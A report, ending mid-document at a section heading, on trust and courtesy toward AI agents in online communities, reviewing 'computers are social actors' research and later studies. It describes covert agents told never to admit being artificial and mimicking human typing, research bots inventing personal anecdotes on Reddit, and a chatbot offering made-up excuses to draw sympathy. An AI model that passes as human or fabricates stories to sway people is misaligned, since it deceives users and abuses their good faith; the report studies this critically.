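# Misplaced trust and courtesy toward AI agents in online communities

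## What trust and courtesy toward an AI agent are, and when they are misplaced

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to take actions as well as write text. Agents now have their own accounts in discussion forums, group chats and shared software projects, where they post, answer questions, send messages and submit code. Some people in these communities thank an agent, patiently explain its mistakes or follow its advice, while others ignore or insult it. People disagree on whether agents get too much trust and courtesy or too little, and on whether the two have to go together.

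*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. The language model produces the text and the reasoning. Ordinary computer code, called the harness, assembles the model's instructions, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, returns the results to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is done. No person has to steer the individual steps, so a reply in a forum thread may come from an agent that nobody is watching.

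### How agents appear in a community

A labelled bot is the simplest case for a reader. On 25 March 2026 Steve Huffman, chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, announced an "App" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Reddit already labelled content from some apps, and the label would also appear on account profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Huffman said, in remarks quoted by Social Media Today, that anyone who sees the label knows "you're interacting with a machine, not a person". The label marks automation of any kind, so in principle a short script that posts match scores and a language model that holds conversations could carry the same label.

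A covert agent has an account that its operator presents as a person's. This takes little, as the experiment in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) illustrates. The researchers placed agents in group chats as teammates, some supportive and some contrarian, and instructed them never to reveal or imply that they were artificial, even if someone asked directly. A few simple rules were enough to imitate the uneven timing of people typing. Each agent scanned the chat about every 25 seconds, with some random variation, and wrote a message half the time. If two agents tried to speak at once, the software held one back for ten seconds.

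In software projects, agents often work openly under their own names. *When Bots Join the Team* (2026) covers bots in open-source projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes. These bots open pull requests (proposed changes that a reviewer must accept or reject), post reviews, merge changes and close inactive discussions. They act visibly in a space all members share, rather than inside one person's workflow as a tool does, and each has a stable name that members can use to address it and refer to it later. These bots follow fixed rules and hold no conversations. Agents built on language models also act visibly under stable names, but they can argue back, and the maintainers who review their work are often volunteers.

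Sometimes a person asks a chatbot for an answer and pastes it into the thread. Strictly speaking, no AI agent is present, since a person holds the account and chose to post. That person can feel embarrassed and can answer for the post, but may not have understood or even read the text. It therefore makes sense to be courteous to the person even when there is no good reason to rely on the text.

Personal agents that join an existing group chat fit none of these descriptions well. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) proposes that six design variables together lead people to come to see such a program as an entity rather than a tool: its name, its visual identity, its presence among their contacts, the source of its personality, its presence alongside other people, and its persistence over time. None of them makes the underlying model more capable. The support for this idea is one engineer's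 experience of building an agent and using it daily, which is weak evidence for a claim about people in general. The paper also points out that a friend in the chat may accept the agent's presence without accepting that it processes every message the group exchanges, and this point about consent does not depend on that experience.

Names and labels can also be false. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Cequence that show impersonation in both directions. In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent, all of them to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying stolen passwords. A genuine personal agent made up to 32,000 requests a day to a telecom carrier's sites while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. These are commercial websites,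 where nobody exchanges thanks or apologies, and the data come from a vendor, so they are weak evidence of how common false names are in communities. Cequence advised judging visitors by their behavior and disregarding the names they give.

### Courtesy and face

Courtesy is polite, patient or grateful treatment of others, whether or not one believes what they say. Someone who thanks a stranger for directions and then checks a map has been courteous without relying on the answer.

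Much of the theory of politeness rests on the idea of "face". The sociologist Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined it as the positive social value that people claim for themselves through the part they play in an encounter. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, built a general model on this idea from a detailed study of Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and English. They divide face into the want for others' approval (positive face) and the want to be free from imposition (negative face). Telling a contributor that their code is poor threatens positive face, while asking for a rewrite by Friday threatens negative face. Phrases such as "I may be missing something" or "if you have time" soften these threats. Brown and Levinson presented the model as universal, but other scholars have disputed how well it applies across cultures.

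Goffman also observed that people in conversation usually accept one another's self-presentation without believing in it, which he called "working" rather than "real" acceptance. So courtesy doesn't require belief, but it can still cost people money. He gave the example of street salesmen, who know that a reluctant customer may buy just to save the salesman's face and avoid a scene, even without thinking any better of the goods. An agent that apologises, or that seems to have worked hard on a request, might put people in the same position, whether or not it has feelings that could be hurt.

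Reciprocity, a habit closely related to courtesy, means returning a favour, disclosure or kindness. Someone whose neighbour waters their plants might later give that neighbour a lift to the airport. Even a favour nobody asked for can create a sense of debt. Doing favours takes a neighbour some effort, which limits how many people they can make feel indebted. But an AI agent can give thousands of compliments and small acts of help at little cost to its operator.

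Giving the benefit of the doubt means assuming an unclear act is well meant until there is evidence against it, as when a friend arrives late and one assumes traffic. Many online communities call this good faith. The blogger Willison (2025) felt it had been abused when he learned that researchers had run covert bots on Reddit. He wrote that he likes to argue with strangers in good faith despite the risk of bots, and that he found it abhorrent that "a fake personal anecdote invented by a research bot" might have shaped his opinion. He later added that the experiment might only have shown that debaters, human or bot, do better when they are allowed to invent stories than when they stick to the truth. That is a fair point, because the abuse was the lying, and a person who invented the same anecdote would have abused good faith just as much.

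### Reliance

Reliance is believing or acting on what another says without checking it, such as following a stranger's directions without looking at a map. Trust is different, though ordinary speech often treats the two as the same. In research on automated machinery, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that may or may not follow from that attitude, since lack of time or a heavy workload can prevent someone from acting on their trust.

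People can rely on an AI system without trusting it. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI terrible at mathematics but used it anyway, because at two in the morning it was the only help available. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other motives for relying on a system that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and exploring what it can do. Survey answers in which people say they distrust AI agents are therefore weak evidence about whether they check what agents tell them.

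Researchers judge whether reliance is justified by comparing it with the quality of the advice in each case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The review started from 729 search results and found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of them with novices as participants. Those studies concern people making decisions with an AI adviser. Reliance is harder to judge on a forum, because the reader may not know that the adviser is a machine and may never learn whether the advice was right.

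Calibration is the match between how far people rely on a source and how reliable it is. Relying too much and relying too little have both done damage. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system failed. They also describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A subtler failure they identify is poor resolution, in which large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A community would have this problem if it trusted agents the right amount on average but trusted the best and worst of them equally.

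### When the response is misplaced

Courtesy, reliance or effort is misplaced when someone gives more or less of it than the other party's conduct and the consequences of a mistake justify. The other party may be an AI agent or a person mistaken for one.

| | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent | A member runs an agent's code unread because its messages are friendly. | A maintainer rejects an agent's correct bug fix without looking at it. |
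| A person taken for an agent | Members follow a link from what looks like the community's official bot, an account that a fraudster runs by hand. | Members jeer at a newcomer whose stiff English reads to them like machine text. |

Platform policy can also lead to the situation in the bottom right cell. Under Reddit's 2026 policy, accounts that show signs of automated posting may have to prove that a human runs them, for instance with a face scan on the user's own device, and Reddit may restrict those that fail. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Huffman said that such prompts would be rare and that most users would not see them. A person flagged by mistake may have to spend time proving they are human, and could be restricted from taking part in the community if they fail.

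Whether trust or courtesy was misplaced depends on whether the response was reasonable given the evidence at the time and what was at stake. A bad outcome does not prove that it was misplaced, because a member may have had good reason to trust an account that later turned out to be malicious.

The sociologist Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated trusting someone as a bet. One of his examples is a London banker who committed £200,000 within minutes, without a contract, because a Norwegian shipowner asked for it by telephone. The banker had to weigh what the bank could lose, what it could gain, and the chance that the shipowner would repay. Coleman's rule is to place trust when the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing is greater than the possible loss divided by the possible gain.

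The same rule applies to an unknown account. Let *p* be the chance that the account deserves good faith, *B* the gain from extending good faith if it does, and *C* the loss if it doesn't. Extending good faith brings a net gain on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an unknown account posts a question and offers some code. A polite reply might bring a gain of 10 if the account deserves it and a loss of 1, for the wasted minute, if it does not. The threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%. Running the code unchecked might also bring a gain of 10, but a malicious program could cause a loss of 90, which puts the threshold at 90/100, or 90%. If *p* is 50%, meaning the member has no idea either way, the polite reply yields 4.5 on average and running the code yields −40, so the member should be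 polite but should not rely on the code.

The member can lower the threshold by first running the code on an isolated machine. If the worst outcome there is a loss of 5, the threshold drops to 5/15, or 33%, so at a *p* of 50% the test is worth running if it takes little effort to set up. If many accounts write to a maintainer, most of them worthless, and *p* falls to 5%, even spending a minute on a considered reply is a net loss on average, though a brief and civil refusal may still take almost no effort.

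*p* is not the chance that the account belongs to a human, since people post malicious code and agents post correct fixes. *p* can also differ between acts, because an account can deserve a friendly answer even when its claims about the code are wrong.

Medicine uses the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. If a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave written cases to 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, and found that fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the formula requires. But a model that added regret and intuition to the formula fitted their choices better than the formula alone, even though they had been told what the formula recommended. If physicians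 who have the numbers decide partly by feel, forum members who don't have them probably do too.

One view, known as "computers are social actors", is that people treat machines as people out of habit, and so extend good faith without weighing *p* or *C*. A rival view is that people give an agent less good faith than they would give a person who behaved identically. Defenders of courtesy argue that it is worth keeping whatever the machine is, partly because the other party may turn out to be human. Which view is right, and where, depends on whether people can tell an agent from a person, whether courtesy brings reliance with it, and whether either makes people easier to manipulate. People also disagree about whether design and community rules can correct misplaced trust and courtesy without making people hostile.

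## The view that people treat machines as people out of habit

When an agent's account is labelled as one, the members who thank it know they are thanking a program. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon developed an explanation for this kind of behaviour in the 1990s, long before chatbots could hold a conversation. Their theory, "computers are social actors" (CASA), holds that people apply social rules to machines automatically, even though they know machines have no feelings.

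In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) trace the habit to evolution. For almost all of human history, anything that held a conversation was a person, so people who responded socially without checking were rarely wrong. Computers are too recent to have changed the habit. Reeves and Nass argue that people follow the rule "When in doubt, treat it as human" because wrongly treating something as human is the safer mistake.

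A few cues are enough to trigger the habit. In the lecture slides *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, Nass listed words, interactivity, a role that people normally fill, apparent intention, and human features such as a face or a voice. An agent that answers questions in a forum thread has the first four, even without a face.

In a 2000 review, Nass and Moon described politeness and reciprocity as "overlearned", meaning that people have practised them so often that they no longer have to think about them. Psychologists call such a routine a script. People follow one when they order a drink at a bar, or when they answer "Very well" to "How did I do?" before forming an opinion. Nass and Moon called the response to computers mindless because people follow the script for dealing with a person and overlook the signs that no person is there.

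Reeves and Nass thought that people rarely sincerely believe a machine is human, and Nass and Moon also rejected the idea that people are knowingly playing along. According to the theory, someone can be polite to a computer, consider such politeness silly, and honestly deny having been polite. Asking people about their behaviour therefore can't show whether the theory is right, and the case for it rests on experiments that measure what they do.

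People can override the habit, just as someone frightened by a film can remember that it's only a film. But Reeves and Nass thought that overriding it took effort, was hard to keep up, and tended to fail when people were tired or busy. If so, a volunteer maintainer would be more likely to treat an agent as a person on the fiftieth message of an evening than on the first.

### A computer that asks how it did

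People who ask about their own work usually get a kinder answer than a third party would. A customer may tell the hairdresser that the haircut is lovely but tell a friend otherwise. In 1994, Nass, Steuer and Tauber based the first of the classic experiments on this tendency. If people are polite to computers, they should rate a computer more kindly when the computer itself asks for the rating. Their answers should also be more alike, because polite answers vary less than honest ones.

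In the experiment Reeves and Nass describe, each participant sat alone at a computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one the participant reported how much they already knew about the subject. After a test, the screen showed which answers were right and displayed a message that the computer had done a great job. Everyone saw the same facts in the same order. Half the participants then filled in an evaluation on that computer, while the other half crossed the room and answered the same questions on an identical machine.

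The participants who stayed where they were rated the computer better on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. When the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, every participant denied having softened an answer for a computer's sake. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, gives the average ratings as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, with ten people in each group. (Reeves and Nass count 22 participants in all.)

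Something about the second computer, such as its place in the room, might have lowered the ratings. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, therefore had a third group answer on paper. In their first study, of 30 people, those who rated the computer on that same computer again gave higher and more uniform ratings than either of the other groups. A second study, also of 30 people, found the same pattern with a voice in place of text. According to Reeves and Nass, a voice made people no more polite than text did, so a text-only forum may offer enough cues to prompt politeness.

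One objection is that participants were being polite to whoever wrote the program. Reeves and Nass replied that no participants reported thinking of a programmer. Those who used two computers also assumed that one person had programmed both, so politeness toward that person should have softened their ratings too. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested the objection directly in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, giving all participants the same interaction but telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. This work supported the idea that people can respond to the computer itself. The objection has more force on a forum, because an agent's operator may well read the replies, and a member who thanks the agent may mean to thank the operator.

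The small samples are a bigger problem. With ten people in a group, only a very large difference can be distinguished from chance, so small studies that report an effect tend to exaggerate it. The design also had no human tutor, so it could show that people followed a social rule with a computer, but not that they followed it as closely as they would have with a person. Experiments that make that comparison are central to the rival view that people follow social rules less closely with machines.

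### Returning a computer's favour

Politeness took these participants no extra effort, since a kind rating is as quick to click as a harsh one. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether people would also work for a computer. Fogg and Nass divided 76 people into four equal groups. In the first task, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed. It returned very useful results to half of them and mediocre results to the rest. In the second task, a computer asked for help in return. Participants could compare as many colours as they liked for a palette it was supposedly building to match human vision. Half did this on the computer they had already used and half on an identical one.

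Among people who had received good help, those who stayed with the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average and spent 104 seconds on the task, against 5.9 comparisons and 60 seconds for those who had switched. They also made fewer mistakes. Among people who had received poor help, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who switched, which Fogg and Nass read as retaliation. So the habit can make people harsher as well as more generous. If the habit extends to agents, a maintainer who has just wasted an hour on an agent's broken code might review its next submission carelessly, even if that submission is good.

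An extra 44 seconds is a small favour, and the published statistics look odd. The *t* of 14.6 reported for the number of comparisons, with 38 people, would put the two groups nearly five standard deviations apart. Differences that large almost never occur in psychology, so the paper may contain a reporting error, though the averages could still be right.

The effect also replicated only partly in Japan. According to Nass's slides, a repeat of the study there found the same attitudes but no difference in behaviour. Nass suggested that people in a collectivist culture treat a second computer of the same brand as part of the same group, so they would reciprocate towards it too. A further study that varied the brand supported this. However, Nass proposed this explanation only after the first prediction had failed, and the slides give no sample sizes, so it needs an independent test. If it's right,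 one agent's good or bad behaviour might also affect how people treat other agents from the same company.

Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried to repeat part of the experiment at the University of Utah. Students imagined that they had survived a plane crash in a desert and ranked items by their value for survival. The computer then offered either relevant advice or useless facts. Students with the helpful computer scored 47 out of 50, and those with the unhelpful one scored 13. The computer then asked all the students to rank colours by brightness for as long as they were willing. Its earlier helpfulness made no significant difference to how much ranking they did.

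The study is weaker evidence against Fogg and Nass than it first appears, because nobody switched to a different computer, so it lacked the comparison that produced the original result. The analysis covered 54 people and left out seven others who had done far more favours than the rest, but those seven may have been the people who felt most indebted. A side result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Agreeable people tend to return favours more readily, but among users of the helpful computer, the more agreeable ones did fewer favours for it.

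### Failed replications

Heyselaar ran the first direct replication of the 1994 politeness experiment, at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original scripts and again gave the computer no voice or picture, and its on-screen text never used the word "I". She had 132 participants, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and the original difference was much larger than that. Participants rated the computer 5.7 on average, whether they answered on that computer or on another one. Answers given on the same computer were also no more uniform than those given on the other.

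Only the rating given on the second computer changed, and it rose. If people had simply stopped being polite to computers, one would expect the same-computer rating to have fallen instead, towards the 4.5 that people once gave on the second computer. One of Heyselaar's caveats is that people today may assume all computers are connected, which would explain the rise because they may have been polite on both. But the two studies were almost thirty years apart, in different countries and on different hardware, so her students may just have liked the tutoring session more. A replication that asked participants whether they thought the two computers were connected would help to decide between these explanations.

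The theory should apply especially well to robots, since they can have a body and a face as well as words. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch tested whether people's evaluations of a robot show the same politeness. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists their study as the only recorded replication of the 1999 paper and classes it as failed. It was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with different equipment, so it could have failed because of the particular robot or setting.

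An earlier result was the opposite of what the theory predicts. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people performed seven tasks with a handheld computer or an early smartphone. They named fewer things they liked and more things they disliked when the device was present, as if they felt no need to be polite to it.

Reeves and Nass wrote that "all people" respond socially to media, whatever their age or experience. These results are evidence against such a broad claim, at least for politeness. They do not refute the whole theory, because it also covers flattery, teamwork, stereotypes and reciprocity, and Heyselaar notes that researchers still need to directly repeat the experiments on those topics.

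### New technology or new habits

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and e-mails, and a computer that praised itself surprised them. She points to studies in which the social response faded with exposure. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. People who talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. If responses to agents fade in the same way, a twenty-minute experiment will overstate how warmly a community treats an agent that has been around for months.

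*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) uses the same reasoning to support the theory, arguing that it should apply to chatbots because they are still emerging. It adds that chatbots give off stronger social cues than desktop computers did. These two reasons lead to different forecasts. If novelty drives the response, people will treat agents less like people as they get used to them. If the cues drive it, the response will last, and may grow as agents become more fluent. Novelty alone explains the older results poorly, since the people in the handheld study had never used such a device and still weren't polite to it.

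Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, point out that the theory was never meant to cover every machine. It applies only to devices that give off enough social cues and that people see as the source of a message, not just as a channel for someone else's. But nobody has established how many cues are enough, so it is easy to explain away a failed experiment by saying there were too few.

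They offer two explanations for the failures. Participants may have realised that they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it as one. Or they may have acted without thinking, but followed a script that they had learned for machines. Gambino and colleagues develop the second idea. In 1997 fewer than 40% of American households owned a computer, and by 2016 more than 80% did, so people have had plenty of time to form such scripts. Few people greet a search engine or thank a cash machine, and they leave out these courtesies without having to think about it. Heyselaar's participants may have clicked through her questionnaire in the same way, as they would any other on-screen rating form.

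This proposal separates the original theory's claim that people respond to machines without thinking from its claim that they respond as they would to a person. The first can be true even if the second is false. The proposal's weakness is that it can fit almost any result after the fact, since warm behaviour can be attributed to the human script and cold behaviour to the machine script. To test it, researchers would need to describe the machine script in advance, for example by recording how people usually address chatbots, and then predict how they will treat an unfamiliar agent. In a community, members used to giving short commands to simple bots might be curt with an AI agent out of the same habit. They would apply the human script to a covert agent because they think it is human.

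### Chatbots that apologise

Two recent studies used chatbots built on language models. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, had 244 people label 20 pictures together with a chatbot, for instance deciding whether an animal was a cat or an owl. The instructions told them the partner was an AI. The chatbot labelled the first 12 pictures correctly and the last eight wrongly. It then apologised and, over four rounds of conversation, blamed its mistakes on dust, poor cooling and long working hours.

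The researchers varied three features of the chatbot. It was either named "Jamie" and pictured as a human silhouette, or named "AI-Bot-002" and pictured as a robot. It either expressed sadness and self-blame or just stated the facts, and it either used emojis or did not. They scored how comforting each participant's messages were on a nine-point scale. Afterwards, they asked participants how sorry they felt for the chatbot and whether they would help it, for example by correcting a wrong label.

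Emotional language had the clearest effect, raising participants' sympathy from 3.3 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale and their willingness to help from 3.8 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The human name and picture raised sympathy less, from 3.7 to 4.3, and made no significant difference to willingness to help when the groups were compared directly. In a statistical model, however, the human identity was indirectly linked to greater willingness to help through increased sympathy. All three features led people to write more comforting messages.

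Even the most human-like chatbot mostly drew mild reassurance, however. Li and colleagues report the comfort scores as logarithms. Converted back, the typical score was about 1.7 for the plain chatbot and 4.4 for the one with all three features. Scores up to 3 mean no emotional support, and scores from 4 to 6 mean limited support, such as telling the chatbot not to worry. The order of events also weakens the claim that sympathy led to comfort, because participants comforted the chatbot before they rated their sympathy. Someone who has just written a kind message may report more sympathy to be consistent.

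In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues studied more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and chatbots that differed in warmth (friendliness), competence (capability and coherence) and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of what someone is going through) predicted every outcome the researchers measured, including how human the chatbot seemed, how close people felt to it, how useful they found it and how much they trusted it. Competence predicted all the outcomes except how human the chatbot seemed. The effects were stronger on personal subjects, such as relationship advice, than on factual ones.

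People in this study responded to competence even when the agent was friendly. But warmth is not evidence that an answer is correct, and if it raises trust anyway, people will trust a friendly agent more than an equally accurate blunt one. The study measured how much participants said they trusted the agent, not how much they relied on it. The effect was stronger on personal subjects, which suggests that warmth would increase trust in an agent more in a support group than in a bug tracker.

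### Habit and deliberate choice

The participants' denials in the classic experiments don't prove that their politeness was automatic, because people forget their reasons and some are embarrassed to admit them. A better test is to distract people, which should stop a considered response but not an automatic one. E. J. Lee did this in 2010 with computers that flattered their users. Participants liked a flattering computer more than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. When they had to do a second task at the same time, the suspicion disappeared. It seems people can warm to a machine without paying attention but need attention to doubt it. Distraction may therefore reduce how carefully community members check an AI agent's claims more than it reduces their courtesy.

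Li and colleagues also see signs of an automatic response in the effect of emojis. Emojis made people's messages more comforting during the conversation but did not make them feel more sympathy or say in a later survey that they were more willing to help. The researchers suggest that people responded to the emojis without thinking, then thought more about the survey question. That is plausible, but the two measures also differ in other ways, since one scored what people wrote in a chat and the other was a single question about the future.

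The reasons participants gave show that comforting the chatbot was largely a choice. One who comforted it wrote, "I know it can't really feel emotions". Another called it "the right thing to do". A third, who saw the plain version, refused because "It's not alive, it doesn't need to be comforted." All three had considered whether a machine deserves sympathy and had reached different conclusions. Even if these reasons are only stories that people tell about a habit, as the theory would suggest, a habit that everyone shares can't easily explain why some people comforted the chatbot and others refused.

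Participants also had little reason to resist the habit, because being too kind to a computer wasted only a minute or two. Maintainers who accept an agent's code unread can put everyone who uses the software at risk, so a careful maintainer has good reason to make the effort that Reeves and Nass thought people usually avoid. But the maintainer has to notice the risk first, and may not look for it when tired and reading a friendly message.

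## The view that people give machines less than they give people

Researchers who compare how people treat machines and other people often find that people who know they are dealing with a machine tend to thank it less, share less with it and feel less toward it. The classic politeness experiments did not make this comparison. If the gap is real, an AI agent that helps someone in a forum will usually get less gratitude than a human member who gives the same help.

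### Awards from a person and from a bot

The evidence closest to everyday life in an online community comes from Reddit. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave users an award worth one dollar, which appears as a badge under a post or comment. Software sent all the awards. Some came from what looked like an ordinary person's account, with a message that began "Hi, Reddit stranger", and others came from an obvious bot, whose message began "I'm a bot, beep boop".

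Each message gave one of four reasons for the award. It praised the recipient's logic, emotional tone or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. That made eight kinds of award, and a ninth group received nothing. The researchers randomly assigned 2,442 posts and comments to these nine conditions, about 270 to each. The posts and comments came from relatively inexperienced users of 12 large forums on subjects such as personal finance, travel and science.

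Recipients' private replies show that they noticed who had written to them and why. Many wrote back, usually to express thanks, and they did so significantly more often when the award seemed to come from a person. Too few recipients replied to the bot for the researchers to compare the four reasons it gave. Senders who seemed human got fewer replies when they mentioned a lottery than when they praised the recipient's logic (*p* = 0.003) or morals (*p* = 0.038). The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

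The awards did not increase posting. Users who won a bot's lottery made fewer contributions over the next 12 hours than users who received no award (*p* = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (*p* = 0.009). Oda and colleagues had predicted the reverse because they expected people to accept a random draw more readily from a machine than from a person.

This apparent backfire could easily be chance. With so many comparisons, some will produce a low *p*-value by luck. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected values after the results surprised them. For eight kinds of award, each compared with no award on one measure, the planned correction would require the lowest *p*-value to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and neither result meets that threshold.

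Reddit had recently rebuilt its award system, and halfway through the data collection it changed how users receive award notifications, so some recipients may never have seen the message. An earlier Reddit experiment with anonymous awards under the old system found that awards did increase people's contributions.

The difference in thanks may have causes other than coldness toward machines. Only the apparent person greeted the recipient, and a greeting invites a reply. Recipients may also have assumed that nobody would read a message sent to a bot. The bot sent only one scripted line, so the result may not apply to an agent that has helped someone with a tax problem over twenty messages. The "human" accounts were also software, and the researchers had assigned their praise at random, so people who replied to those accounts were thanking software too.

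### Less kindness, similar trust

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of 146 studies in which people dealt with either an agent or a human who performed equally well. Each difference is given as Hedges' *g*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A negative value means people gave the agent less, or rated it or the interaction lower. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

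| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear difference** | | |
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
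| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Sensing a real social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| **No clear difference** | | |
| Finding the interaction natural | −0.37 | −1.24 to 0.50 |
| Pleasant feelings | −0.23 | −0.57 to 0.12 |
| Enjoying the interaction | −0.18 | −0.69 to 0.32 |
| Seeing rapport or empathy in the partner | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.09 |
| Perceived workload | −0.16 | −0.54 to 0.23 |
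| Trust, as people report it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Emotional arousal | −0.09 | −0.34 to 0.17 |
| Engagement with the task | −0.06 | −0.31 to 0.19 |
| Trust, as people act on it | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Adapting to the partner | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Feeling in control | 0.01 | −0.14 to 0.16 |
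| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Wanting to interact again | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.31 |

The gap in helping and sharing is substantial (*g* = −0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the people paired with an agent were less generous than the average person paired with a human.

When trust was measured by what people did, which is close to what this report calls reliance, they trusted machines and other people about equally. The data were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The evidence on what people say about their trust was less clear, and they may report slightly less trust in machines. So people seem to hold back kindness from machines much more than they hold back reliance.

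Some of the gaps between how people treated agents and humans depended on the setting. People liked agents less than humans when the two looked different (−0.54), but almost as much when they looked alike (−0.06). They also rated agents as less competent than humans, and this gap was larger face to face (−0.71) than through a computer (−0.28). Both gaps may therefore be small in a text forum, where an agent's posts look like everyone else's. The gap in generosity varied little between studies.

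Nearly all this evidence predates today's agents. The included studies were published between 2003 and 2024, and no study using generative AI met the inclusion criteria. Most covered a single encounter between two parties, whereas members of a community may deal with the same agent for months in front of an audience.

### Closeness and empathy

More recent experiments give people identical text and change only what they believe about its source. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students at German universities exchange answers with a partner online. The questions were either small talk or more intimate, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, taking some from real students and others from PaLM 2, a Google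 language model that wrote as fictional students.

Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles. Among those who believed the partner was human, participants felt closer after the intimate questions when the language model had written the answers (4.5 on average) than when a student had (3.9). The model's answers revealed more about the supposed writer, and people felt closer to partners who revealed more. Small talk produced no significant difference.

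The researchers then told other participants that their partner was an AI. Across both sources of answers, this lowered closeness after the intimate questions from 4.2 to 3.7 and made people's own replies about 8% shorter, though just as personal. Closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation, compared with 1.2 points among those who believed the partner was human.

The paper's full title says AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human". This overstates the result, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage over real students was not significant (*p* = 0.155). The finding that the AI label lowered closeness overall has better support (*p* = 0.028).

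People also value emotional support less when they believe it comes from an AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply written by a language model. The researchers told them that either an AI or a person had written it. When participants believed a person had written the reply, they found it more empathic and supportive, and they felt better after reading it.

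Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies with 272 people and a different language model. The gap between the labels was 0.47 standard deviations, against 0.34 in the original. But both groups rated the reply's empathy above 8 out of 10 on average, including the people who believed an AI had written it.

People may also avoid AI support that they would have liked. In the four studies of *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, 691 participants chose to receive empathy from a human in about 60% of trials. Yet when they chose an AI's reply, they rated it as better than a human's and said it made them feel more heard. A member of a support forum might skip an agent's answer and wait for a worse one from a person.

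### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

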